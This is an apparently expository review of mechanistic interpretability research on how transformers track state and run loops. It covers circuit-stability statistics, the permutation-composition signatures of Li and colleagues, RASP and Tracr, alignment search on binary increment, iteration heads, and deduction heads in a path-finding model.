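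Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) later explained some of this variation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found that extreme scores on single prompts mostly come from the small denominator. For one prompt, the distance between a circuit's score and the ideal value of 1 grew from 0.27 to about 80 as they added connections, although a larger circuit should fit better. Such values were typical of prompts on which the full model barely distinguished the clean input from the corrupted one.

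The circuits themselves are also unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit using each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Some settings of the search method produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit for the same task was below 0.1. The researchers want papers to report such figures, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

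Part of the instability comes from how researchers search for circuits. Patching every connection separately is slow, so common methods estimate each one's effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change. The standard method averages the gradients at evenly spaced points between the corrupted and the clean input. Wu and colleagues instead weighted each gradient by how far the activation moves around that point. Under resampling, their circuits overlapped at least as much as the standard method's, and often more.

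The circuits still depended on wording. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues had found an average overlap of 0.80 after rewording prompts, but they compared circuits for whole datasets rather than single prompts, and did not reword the verb task.

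Two circuits with different connections may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits worked across all frequencies, even though they looked specialised for rare or common tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared across most frequency bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference.

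They also found that a common but lenient test, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, could inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Keeping only the selected connections avoids this. Researchers can now measure circuits more reliably than in 2024, but a score still means little unless readers know which ablation method was used, because the method partly determines what the circuit has to do.

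### Ranking the evidence

The weakest useful claim is that information is present in the model's activations. For a loop, selective probes for the intermediate states would support that claim. An attention map could also show where a head might have read each value from.

Evidence that the model uses the information ranks higher, and requires an intervention, ideally one that produces the specific wrong answer the algorithm predicts.

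The strongest evidence shows that a stated mechanism suffices for the behaviour. In this test, researchers scramble everything the mechanism treats as irrelevant, and the model should still perform nearly as well. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so most fail the test. More than one mechanism may also pass it. For a loop, the stated mechanism must include the update rule as well as the states.

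## How is a model compared with a hand-written algorithm?

An algorithm written out in full specifies the intermediate states and the update rule, so researchers can predict what they should find inside a model that runs it. They usually write several such reference algorithms for one task and work out what probes, patching and other tests would show at every layer for each one. This pattern of predicted results is the algorithm's signature. They then run the tests on a trained model and see which signature the results match. The approach works for tasks as different as adding numbers and learning from examples in a prompt, where the reference algorithm is gradient descent.

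*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) makes this comparison for models trained to compose permutations. The models read a series of rearrangements of three (S3) or five (S5) objects and had to give the objects' order after each one, without writing any intermediate steps.

### Four candidate algorithms

Let a_t be the t-th permutation in the input and s_t the order of the objects after applying it. When two permutations are written side by side, the left one is applied first. Let h_{t,l} be what position t holds after layer l. Before the first layer, position t holds only a_t.

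The sequential algorithm is a loop with one step per layer. Position t keeps a_t until layer t, which combines it with the state at the previous position:

h_{t,l} = a_t, if l < t

h_{t,t} = h_{t-1,t-1} a_t = s_t

Later layers leave s_t unchanged.

The parallel algorithm computes the state at every position in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. For three objects, such a method works much like the solution for the train on a circular track. It counts swaps modulo 2 and rotations of all three objects modulo 3. Nobody knows such a method for five objects.

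The associative algorithm is the associative scan, in which each layer doubles the stretch of input that a position covers:

h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^(l-1),l-1} h_{t,l-1}

After layer l, position t holds the combined effect of the last 2^l permutations. If the input up to position t contains at most 2^l permutations, this combined effect is the state s_t.

In the parity-associative algorithm, each position holds two quantities. The first is the state's parity (whether it is an even or odd permutation), which early layers compute for all positions at once by counting the odd permutations so far. The second, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement, is whatever else the model needs to identify the state. With three objects, the parity leaves three possible orders, and the complement determines which one it is. The model builds up the complement with a scan. The algorithm is incomplete because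 Li and colleagues deliberately left open how two complements combine, since different training runs seemed to represent them differently.

### What each algorithm predicts

Li and colleagues used linear probes to find at which layer they could read off the state and its parity. They also used a form of activation patching called prefix patching. They ran the model on a clean and a corrupted input that differ only in the first permutation, then copied the activations at positions 1 to t of one layer from the clean run into the corrupted one. If this restores the clean answer, the later layers still use information about the first permutation from those positions. If it doesn't, the information has already moved to a later position.

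On an input of eight permutations, a sequential model has finished the first two states, s_1 and s_2, after layer 2, so a probe can read two of the eight states. The answer then depends on the first permutation only through the state at position 2, which layer 3 will read, so restoring position 1 alone no longer recovers the answer. A model that runs a scan has finished the first four states after layer 2. Its last position reads position 4 next, so researchers have to restore positions 1 to 4.

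| After layer | Sequential: readable states | Sequential: shortest prefix that restores the answer | Associative: readable states | Associative: shortest prefix that restores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1 position | 2/8 | 2 positions |
| 2 | 2/8 | 2 positions | 4/8 | 4 positions |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3 positions | 8/8 | all 8 |
| 8 | 8/8 | all 8 | 8/8 | all 8 |

Both measures grow linearly with depth for the loop and exponentially for the scan. For the parallel algorithm, both jump to the full length at the same fixed layer.

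If the model uses the parity-associative algorithm, the state probe should improve exponentially, while the parity probe should reach 100% early on. The patching results should depend on whether the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity. If they do, the pattern should match that of a scan. If the parities differ, the last position already holds the wrong parity after the early layers. Restoring earlier positions after that point can still correct the complement, but the model's answer will have the wrong parity. Averaged over all pairs, patching in a region of the middle layers should restore the answer only about halfway.

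### What the models had learned

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, training on 90% of them and keeping the rest for analysis. Most of their tests used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text. They also trained larger Pythia models and several sizes of GPT-2, some pretrained and some from scratch.

On both S3 and S5, each model matched the signature of either the associative algorithm or the parity-associative algorithm. Probing and patching always gave the same result for a given model. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the training data could produce models that matched different algorithms.

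In both groups, the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, a probe could also read the parity from early layers. By about the second layer of such a model on S3, the state probe gave the correct state a probability of about one third, as expected if only the parity was known. In associative models, a linear probe could read the parity either from the last layer only or not at all.

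Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation, which was inevitable because the models had only 12 layers for 100 inputs. The signatures also indicate what the models did instead. The absence of the parallel algorithm on S3 is more surprising, since a method with a fixed number of layers exists for permutations of three objects.

Two further tests supported the scan. In the first, the researchers set the activations at one position at a time to zero. In early layers, this damaged the answer whichever position they chose. In deeper layers, the positions that mattered lay further and further apart, and near the end none of them mattered. In the second test, the researchers traced the strongest attention links leading to an associative model's final answer. These links formed a tree whose branches reached further back in later layers, though some links crossed or were redundant.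 Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap.

Attention patterns also differed between the two groups. Parity-associative models had heads that attended almost exclusively to odd permutations, which a model must do to count them. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones. On S3, the best head scored 90.1% in a parity-associative model and 3.3% in an associative one. On S5, the scores were 83.6% and 5.9%. These results are consistent with those from probing and patching.

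The complement remains the least understood part. Near the last layer of parity-associative models on S3, the six states formed a triangular prism. Parity determined a state's position along the prism's length, and the complement determined which of the triangle's three corners it occupied. Which states shared a corner varied between runs. In a model trained on S5, the states formed four clusters that depended on the final position of one particular object. These clusters provide only a fraction of the information needed to tell 60 states apart.

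### Errors, training and robustness

The two groups made different errors, as their signatures would suggest. Li and colleagues measured the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In associative models, accuracy on the state and on its parity (whether the order is even or odd) fell below that threshold at the same length. In parity-associative models, accuracy on parity stayed above it at longer lengths than accuracy on the state did.

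Associative models generally handled longer inputs, but both kinds failed abruptly at lengths close to those in the training data. A perfect scan through 12 layers could cover 4,096 permutations, so the limit came from what the models had learned, not their depth. Depth can be the limit in smaller networks. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on products of 8 to 128 group elements. Without a chain of thought, accuracy collapsed at a length that grew with the number of layers.

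During training, parity-associative models first learned the parity across all 100 positions and then learned the states, starting with short inputs. Associative models learned both together, converged faster and usually reached a lower error. Because this difference appeared early, Li and colleagues classified the models in their remaining experiments by their error curves after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full probing and patching results. The evidence for these later classifications is therefore somewhat weaker.

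Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if trained from scratch.

Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on an intermediate task. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended towards the associative algorithm. To steer models towards the associative algorithm instead, they generated documents in which the "words" were the six permutations of three objects and each topic favoured some of them. Models first trained to predict the next word in these documents always learned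 the associative algorithm. Training models first to predict random permutations did not change how often they learned each algorithm.

The researchers thought that starting with short sequences might discourage the parity heuristic, but it did not. They trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10, then 25, 50 and finally 100 permutations. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. All five mastered sequences of 25, but only the two associative models could then handle 50 before training on that length.

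The parity experiment makes the interpretation more credible because it tests for a causal effect. If the early parity signal had no influence on how the models solved the task, parity training would probably not have changed the mechanism so consistently.

### Programs written for transformers

Li and colleagues derived their signatures by hand. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language designed for transformers that makes the link between an algorithm and a network more exact. Its variables are sequences with one value per token. One kind of operation works on each position separately, like an MLP, while another selects positions and averages their values, like an attention head. Researchers can work out from a RASP program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it.

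*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training. Its main example computes the proportion of "x" characters, as does the compiled model in Miller and colleagues' ablation test. The program marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, then averages the marks over all positions so far. The compiler lists the values each variable can take and translates the marking step into an MLP and the averaging step into an attention head. It then arranges these components in layers and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Of the 14 dimensions in the finished model's residual stream, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the proportion.

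Compiled models let researchers check whether their interpretability tools find the right mechanism. Trained models rarely separate variables as cleanly. They often store several variables in overlapping directions, as compiled models did when Lindner and colleagues compressed them into fewer dimensions. To find a program's variables in a trained model, researchers need a method that doesn't assume each variable has its own neurons.

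### Finding a program's variables in a trained model

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron's value depends on both inputs. The network answers "yes" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1).

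Suppose researchers run the network on (0, 1) but replace the first neuron's value with its value from the run on (1, 1). If that neuron represented the first input, the network should answer "yes". But the sum is only 1.54, so it answers "no". If the researchers first rotate the two values back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds exactly one input, and every such swap has the predicted effect.

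A swap of this kind is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an algorithm to predict the result. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm does when its variable receives the corresponding new value. Distributed alignment search is a method that uses gradient descent to find the rotation with the highest interchange accuracy. For a variable with two values, it can look for a single direction r of length 1 and swap only the part of the activation along it:

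h_new = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) r

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, used this method on binary increment, the task of adding 1 to a binary number. Their reference program is in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which attention picks out a single position and intermediate values are true or false. For a number with bits b_1 to b_n, highest first, it defines three variables at each position k:

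B(k) = b_k

C(k) = b_{k+1} AND b_{k+2} AND ... AND b_n

Y(k) = B(k) XOR C(k)

B is the input bit, and C is the carry, which is 1 if all the bits to the right of B are 1. The last position has no bits to its right, and its carry is 1 by convention, which supplies the 1 to be added. Y is the output bit, which is 1 if exactly one of B and C is 1. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 01011 (11 in decimal), which becomes 01100 (12).

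| Position k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output bit Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A person would probably compute the carry with a loop, starting at the right with a carry of 1 and passing it on for as long as the bits are 1. The program instead computes the carry at all positions at once. In Strobl and colleagues' version, an attention operation at each position checks for a 0 further right, and the carry is 1 if there is none.

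Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on numbers of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 bits, and the models made no errors on numbers that were not in the training data. On 16-bit numbers, the search found each variable in the location expected from the hand-written program (chance is 0.5).

| Variable | Where it aligned best | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input bit | Attention, layer 1 | 0.98 |
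| Carry | MLP, layer 1 | 0.96 |
| Output bit | MLP, layer 2 | 0.97 |

The search failed on an untrained transformer, where interchange accuracy stayed at about 0.5. It also failed when the researchers replaced XOR with AND or OR in the program, which lowered accuracy for the output bit to 0.52 and 0.54. Linear probes read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swaps along the probes' directions gave an interchange accuracy of only 0.68 to 0.82. The model evidently does not always use a direction that works well for reading a variable.

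Lu and colleagues also tracked the alignment during training. After about 1,800 steps, the 16-bit model had memorised its training examples, but interchange accuracy was still at chance. Between steps 12,500 and 18,600, the input bit, the carry and the output bit aligned in that order, and accuracy on new numbers rose at the same time.

The carry is the most informative of the three results. Any accurate model must hold the output bit after its last layer, so the 0.97 there is weak evidence of which method the model uses. The AND and OR programs are easy to reject because they give wrong answers to the task. A harder test would have compared the program with a different algorithm that gets every answer right, such as the loop.

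Interchange accuracy shows that later layers use the value of the carry. With only these variables, it could not have distinguished a loop from a search for a 0, because both would produce that value. The argument against a loop is that two layers cannot pass a carry through 23 positions one at a time. The model also could not run the loop in its written output, because it writes the highest bit first and the carry starts from the lowest bit.

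High interchange accuracy can mislead in other ways. In an experiment on sentence pairs, Geiger and colleagues reached 100% for a variable that seemed to record whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the model had only stored the identities of the two words side by side. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that a swap can also activate a direction the model does not normally use. The developers of alignment search disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), arguing that even good explanations can count as illusions under the paper's definition. The method also depends on restricting the search to rotations, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues' theorem on unrestricted decoding, from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), applies here too.

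### Algorithms nobody has written down

Li and colleagues describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient. A model that runs a scan must show the scan's signature, but so might a model that does something else. The comparison can only pick the best match from the candidate algorithms. As far as Li and colleagues knew, nobody had proposed the parity-associative algorithm before. Without it, about half of their GPT-2 models would have matched no candidate well.

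Researchers who know a task exactly may still miss some of the algorithms that solve it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) compares 46 small models with a hand-written method for carrying digits and finds causal evidence that the models use it. But the paper cautions that a model may have learned a different valid algorithm.

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how small networks multiply two permutations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated an earlier team's experiment exactly and matched the networks to a different algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure in the weights that both teams had missed. They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For 45% of the networks trained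 on S5, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and took a third of the time needed to try every input. The two older explanations yielded no useful guarantee.

Li and colleagues left open whether language models use the same mechanisms for ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied descriptions in which objects are put somewhere, moved or removed. The models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating the situation step by step across tokens or layers. They handled removal by attaching a tag that suppressed the object everywhere. This rule led to predictable mistakes, so researchers would be unlikely to include it in a list of correct algorithms.

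Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, avoid the list by extracting a program from the model itself. They rewrite a small transformer as a very long RASP-like program, remove every part that barely affects the output and, where they can, replace learned operations with simple ones from a library. They accept the result if its predictions match the model's on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short, readable programs for models that could handle longer inputs than those in training, but it did not work for models that couldn't. Li and colleagues' permutation models may well be among the latter, since they failed on inputs not much longer than those in training.

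## Which attention heads carry a loop that is written out in text?

Li and colleagues' permutation models had to give every state in a single pass, with far fewer layers than steps. A model that writes down each state has an easier task because it applies the update rule only once per token. Cabannes and colleagues worked out by hand how a two-layer transformer could do this, then trained small models to see whether they would learn the same method. They named the circuit an iteration head, although it uses two attention heads, one in each layer.

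### The circuit on paper

Position 0 holds a token that names the task, and EoI marks the end of the input. The full sequence for the parity string 0 1 1 0 1 looks like this.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | EoI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the model has just written the second state, the 1 at position 8. To write the third state, it needs the third input, which is at position 3.

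| Component | Operation at position 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | Finds the end-of-input marker and copies its position | 6 |
| MLP, layer 1 | Subtracts the marker's position from the current one and adds 1 | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 |
| Attention, layer 2 | Copies the input at position 3 | x_3 = 1 |
| MLP, layer 2 | Applies the update rule to the old state and the input | F(1, 1) = 0 |

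The model writes 0 at position 9 and repeats the same operations there, where the subtraction gives 4. No head has to fetch the old state, because it is the token at the current position and the residual stream still holds it. In the first step, the marker stands in for the initial state, and 6 − 6 + 1 = 1 leads to the first bit. For L inputs, the marker is at position L + 1 and the model writes state t from position L + t, so the subtraction always gives the number of the input it needs:

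(L + t) − (L + 1) + 1 = t

The model needs this subtraction because the strings vary in length. If every string had five bits, the second head could always attend five positions back. The model stores each position as a learned vector rather than as a number, so training has to find weights that turn the vectors for 8 and 6 into a query that matches the key at position 3. The same weights have to produce the right query for every other pair of positions.

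Only the last row of the table depends on the task. The two heads and the first MLP would work the same way for any iterative algorithm, and a large enough second MLP could compute any update rule F.

### What training produced

Cabannes and colleagues trained models with two layers, one head per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. The tasks were copying a string of bits, computing parity, and updating a state at each input by multiplying it by the input and adding 1, modulo 11. The strings had up to 32 inputs, and the models trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data).

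The attention maps of models trained on copying or parity matched the circuit. In a parity string of 29 bits, the marker is at position 30. From that row on, the first head's map had its weight in column 30, forming a vertical line. The second head's map showed a diagonal line, because the weight moved one input to the right with each state the model wrote. The maps barely differed between strings of the same length. The heads therefore followed the step number rather than the bit values, as a program's loop counter does.

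To compare many models, the researchers scored each head by the fraction of steps on which it put more than half of its attention weight on the position the circuit predicts. A head that gave the predicted positions weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 over four steps would score 0.75. The score treats a weight of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99, and it does not measure what the head copies.

Cabannes and colleagues therefore also intervened on the attention weights. When they forced both heads to follow the ideal maps and set all other weights to zero, accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed either the first head's focus on the marker or the second head's focus on input t, accuracy fell to near chance. The predicted connections were thus sufficient for the task, and each was necessary.

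The first of these tests also gives some evidence that the models used the states they had written. Under the ideal maps, position 8 can draw only on its own token, the marker and position 3, so a model that recounted all the bits at every step should have failed. But the first layer might already have gathered information about the first two bits into the vector at position 3. A more direct test would have been to change a written state and check whether the next one changed accordingly, but the researchers did not report one.

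### Separating the loop from the update rule

If the heads only control the loop, researchers should be able to replace the update rule without changing the heads. Cabannes and colleagues took a model that had learned to copy, for which the rule is F(s, x) = x, and retrained only its second MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs. Copying doesn't use the previous state s, but the residual stream had carried it to the second MLP anyway.

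This shows that the frozen layers supplied everything a new update rule needed, but not that the update rule always sits in the second MLP, because an MLP retrained on a new task can learn to use whatever information reaches it. In more general settings, Cabannes and colleagues found that the second MLP computed F together with the matrices that determine what the second head copies and the final matrix that scores the tokens.

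In another experiment, the researchers let the whole model keep learning. They first trained it for 200 epochs on the modulo-11 rule, with strings of up to 16 inputs, and then switched to parity. The iteration head had formed by then, and the model learned parity in fewer than 30 further epochs, compared with about 1,000 for models trained only on parity. Both figures come from averages over 100 runs.

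Parity took longer to learn from scratch than the modulo-11 rule, although it looks like the simpler task. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that parity has too many solutions, which pull the weights in different directions during training. The order of the inputs matters for the modulo-11 rule, which rules out many solutions. The second head's score varied widely between runs on parity, which fits this explanation.

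### Models that found other methods

Some of the two-layer models did not learn the ideal circuit. The first head almost always found the marker, except when the longest training strings were very short. The second head was less consistent, especially in models with small vectors, which had trouble learning the subtraction.

Some of these models sub-sampled the input. While reading the string, the first layer copied each input to the position on its right, so that position 4 held both the third and the fourth input. The second head could then attend to even positions only, using position 4 for both steps. The model then has to learn the subtraction for only half as many target positions, but it must also pick the right one of the two inputs. A head of this kind would score only about 0.5 even if it fetched the right information at every step, so a low score doesn't mean the model has stopped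 looping. It is unclear how common such variants are, because the researchers did only one training run for each combination of vector size and maximum length.

A three-layer model with two heads per layer learned a similar circuit, but spread it across heads and layers. Cabannes and colleagues could recognise it because they already knew the two-layer version.

The one-layer models are a more serious exception. A one-layer model cannot first compute a position and then fetch the input from it. On the modulo-11 rule, one-layer models did much worse than two-layer ones. On parity, however, a one-layer model wrote correct chains using a fundamentally different circuit, which the researchers did not identify.

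Later theoretical work describes several cases in which one layer is enough. Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, studied sequences in which a fixed number of permutations, L, is followed by the states. The permutation the model needs next is always L positions back, so a single head can find it from the distance alone. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) analyses a one-layer, one-head model whose attention layer learns which positions contribute to the parity at each written step.

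In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, the model has no position information. Its inputs are short equations such as b = +a and c = −b, and it writes the variables' values one at a time. After writing the value of b, it can identify the next equation because that equation defines a variable in terms of b. After training, the attention maps had two diagonal lines, one on the latest written value and the other on the next equation.

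These cases show that not every written loop needs the marker and the subtraction, which are a way to find the next input by its position when the length varies. None of the cases explains how the one-layer parity model of Cabannes and colleagues worked.

Forner and colleagues also derived equations for how retrieval and the update rule develop during training. At first, the head spreads its attention over many permutations, and the part of the model that applies them learns a blend. The head then concentrates on the right permutation, which lets that part learn each one properly. This fits the transfer experiment, in which a model that already had an iteration head needed little time to learn a new rule. But Forner and colleagues built their model with retrieval and update already separated, so their result cannot show that ordinary transformers separate them this way.

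### Where a larger model stores the update rule

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the update rule in larger networks. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on three groups with 60 elements each, including A5, the even permutations of five objects. The model read a whole series of permutations, then wrote the state that resulted from each one in turn.

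In activation patching, the components that mattered for the next state were mainly the first MLP, at the position of the current input, and the last few MLPs, at the position of the previous state. The last MLP alone accounted for 72% of the rise in the correct state's score.

The 60 possible inputs and 60 previous states form 3,600 combinations, and exactly 60 of them lead to any given next state. For each neuron in the late MLPs, Zhang and colleagues took the 60 combinations for which the neuron most raised the score of the resulting state, and compared them with the 60 that lead to each state. They could assign 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to a state, using a lenient F1 threshold of 0.2, compared with 0.017 for random choices. The match was perfect for 15.5% of the neurons.

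Different combinations that led to the same state activated nearly identical sets of neurons, while combinations that led to different states activated sets that hardly overlapped. This is good evidence that the last layers represent the new state regardless of how the model arrived at it. It is weaker evidence about how the model computes the state, because a model that recomputed each state from the whole input could activate the same neurons.

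Zhang and colleagues found that some attention heads consistently moved the current input to the position of the previous state, as the second head does in an iteration head. When they blocked attention between those two positions, the accuracy of a probe for the current input fell from over 90% to nearly zero. Patching any single head had little effect, perhaps because several heads carried the same information. On longer sequences, the model also gathered information about the inputs at the token that separates them from the written states, and other heads read it from there.

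### When the written state is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also put wrong states into the written chain. Errors in older states had almost no effect on the next state, but an error in the most recent one reduced accuracy to 1.7%, which shows that the model depended on it.

The result does not quite show that the model applied the update rule to the altered state. In a group, applying the same permutation to two different states always gives two different results, so a model that continued from the altered state would give the originally correct answer 0% of the time. A model that guessed at random among the 60 states would give it 1.7% of the time. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often the model gave the specific wrong answer that follows from the altered state.

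Training on chains with such errors raised accuracy on them from 1.7% to 89.6%. A probe could then read the true previous state from the model's activations, even though the text contained a false one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model recovered the true state from its own earlier computation. When the model is about to write a state, the vector at the current position already contains its prediction, and later positions can read that vector whatever token ends up in the text. This fits their explanation of what happened when they blocked the last layer from attending to that earlier position: probe accuracy for the next state fell from over 90% to almost zero. The same block made little difference in a model trained without errors. A model can thus learn to pass its state along through hidden activations, and the written chain is then not a reliable record of the loop.

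A model that writes out its loop can still fail on longer inputs. After training on sequences of up to 20 permutations, the model got 99% right at length 20, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and none at 30. An LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths. The neurons that represent the states became much less reliable on sequences longer than those in training.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* links such failures to attention. In some tasks, such as counters, exactly one action takes any given state to any other. For these tasks, the paper proves that attention concentrates on the relevant equations and that the trained model can handle problems far longer than those it was trained on. If the state is instead the location of a single object, many permutations move it from one given place to another. Attention is then more diffuse, and the model can only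 handle problems up to a fixed multiple of the training length. The paper also proves that such a model can extend its range by training on its own chains, which double in length at each stage.

### Similar heads in pretrained language models

The models described so far learned one narrow task from data that spelled out every state. Evidence from general-purpose language models is more recent and less complete. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, discusses iteration heads alongside a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues, who found early-layer heads that move information in the language model Llama-2. The survey describes an iteration head as attending to earlier generated text, such as "Step 4" when writing "Step 5". This differs from the original circuit, where the heads attend only to the marker and the input.

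Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the closest counterpart to the iteration head in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They hid short records, each giving a city's score, in essays of about 10,000 tokens and asked two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, how many records there were. When the models answered directly, some heads spread their attention over most of the records at once. When the models first listed the records in a chain of thought, some heads attended mainly to the next record each time the model was about to write an item. In one example, about 90% of a Qwen head's attention to the records went to the next one.

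Shan and colleagues scored each head by its attention to the next record and then disabled the highest-scoring ones, 128 of 1,152 heads in Qwen and 6 heads in Gemma. This raised the rate at which the models failed to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Disabling random heads in the same layers raised it by only 10 and 7 points. The final count was a less specific measure, because disabling random heads also raised its error rate by 37 and 57 points.

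They then tested whether the models keep track of their place in the list. They used lists without numbers so that the models couldn't read off how many items they had written. In one version of the test, they replaced the activations for the fifth item with those from the sixth. A model that had just listed the fifth record would normally continue with the sixth. If the activations encode its position in the list, it should now skip to the seventh.

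| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped one record, as predicted | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Skipped one record when given its own activations (control) | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| After a successful skip, continued with the record after that | 24 of 24 | 20 of 21 |

The intervention thus caused the specific mistake expected if the models run a loop, and they continued from the new position without further intervention. The final count also depended on the written list. When the models gave that count, erasing their representations of the list reduced accuracy from 97% to 1% for Qwen and from 70% to 15% for Gemma, while erasing those of the original records left it unchanged.

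Training on written lists may be enough to produce such heads. Shan and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers from scratch to count certain letters in scrambled Shakespeare. One listed each letter before answering. It developed heads in its last layer that attended to the next occurrence, and it reached 95% accuracy. The other answered directly, developed heads with broad attention, and reached 21%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

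The pretrained models thus retrieve one item at a time and keep a state that determines what they retrieve next, as an iteration head does. But their circuit cannot be the same, because the records lie at irregular intervals and subtracting positions would not find them. The activations that Shan and colleagues moved contained the record's content as well as its place in the list, so the models may have located the record that comes after a particular city without keeping a count. The researchers have not yet found the components that update the state when the model retrieves a record.

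## Can successive layers repeat the same step?

A model that must output its next move without writing down intermediate steps has to compute those steps in its layers. If the layers have separate weights, the model can loop only if training builds the same operation into several of them. Brinkmann and colleagues found such repetition in the six-layer path-finding transformer on which they used causal scrubbing.

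The model has 1.2 million parameters and one attention head per layer. Its input lists the arrows of a binary tree with 16 nodes, followed by a goal, which is always a leaf, and then the root. The model then writes the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. At each fork, it has to work out which branch contains the goal before it writes the next node. The researchers trained it on 150,000 trees out of more than 10^19 possible ones, so it could not have memorised the task. On 15,000 unseen trees, it wrote the whole path correctly 99.7% of the time.

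### Climbing the tree one level per layer

One example is a small tree with the arrows 9→4, 5→9, 5→3, 7→5 and 7→2, where the root is 7 and the goal is 4. The model works up from 4, which involves no choices because every node has only one parent, whereas going down from 7 would require choosing between 5 and 2.

| Layer | What the attention head does | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
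| 1 | Copies the start of each arrow to the position of its end, and copies the goal to the last position | 4 |
| 2 | Finds the arrow that ends at 4 and copies its start | 9 |
| 3 | Finds the arrow that ends at 9 and copies its start | 5 |
| 4 | Finds the arrow that ends at 5 and copies its start | 7 |

In layer 4 the climb reaches 7, the current node, so the next node on the path is 5. Brinkmann and colleagues call a head that climbs one level in this way a deduction head. It needs the first layer to put each arrow's start and end at one position, because it finds an arrow by its end and copies its start.

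This fits the definition of an iterative algorithm. The state is the latest node, and the update rule replaces it with its parent. No new input arrives between steps, since every layer can read the same arrows. The earlier nodes also remain in the residual stream, so the last position gradually collects the path from the goal upwards.

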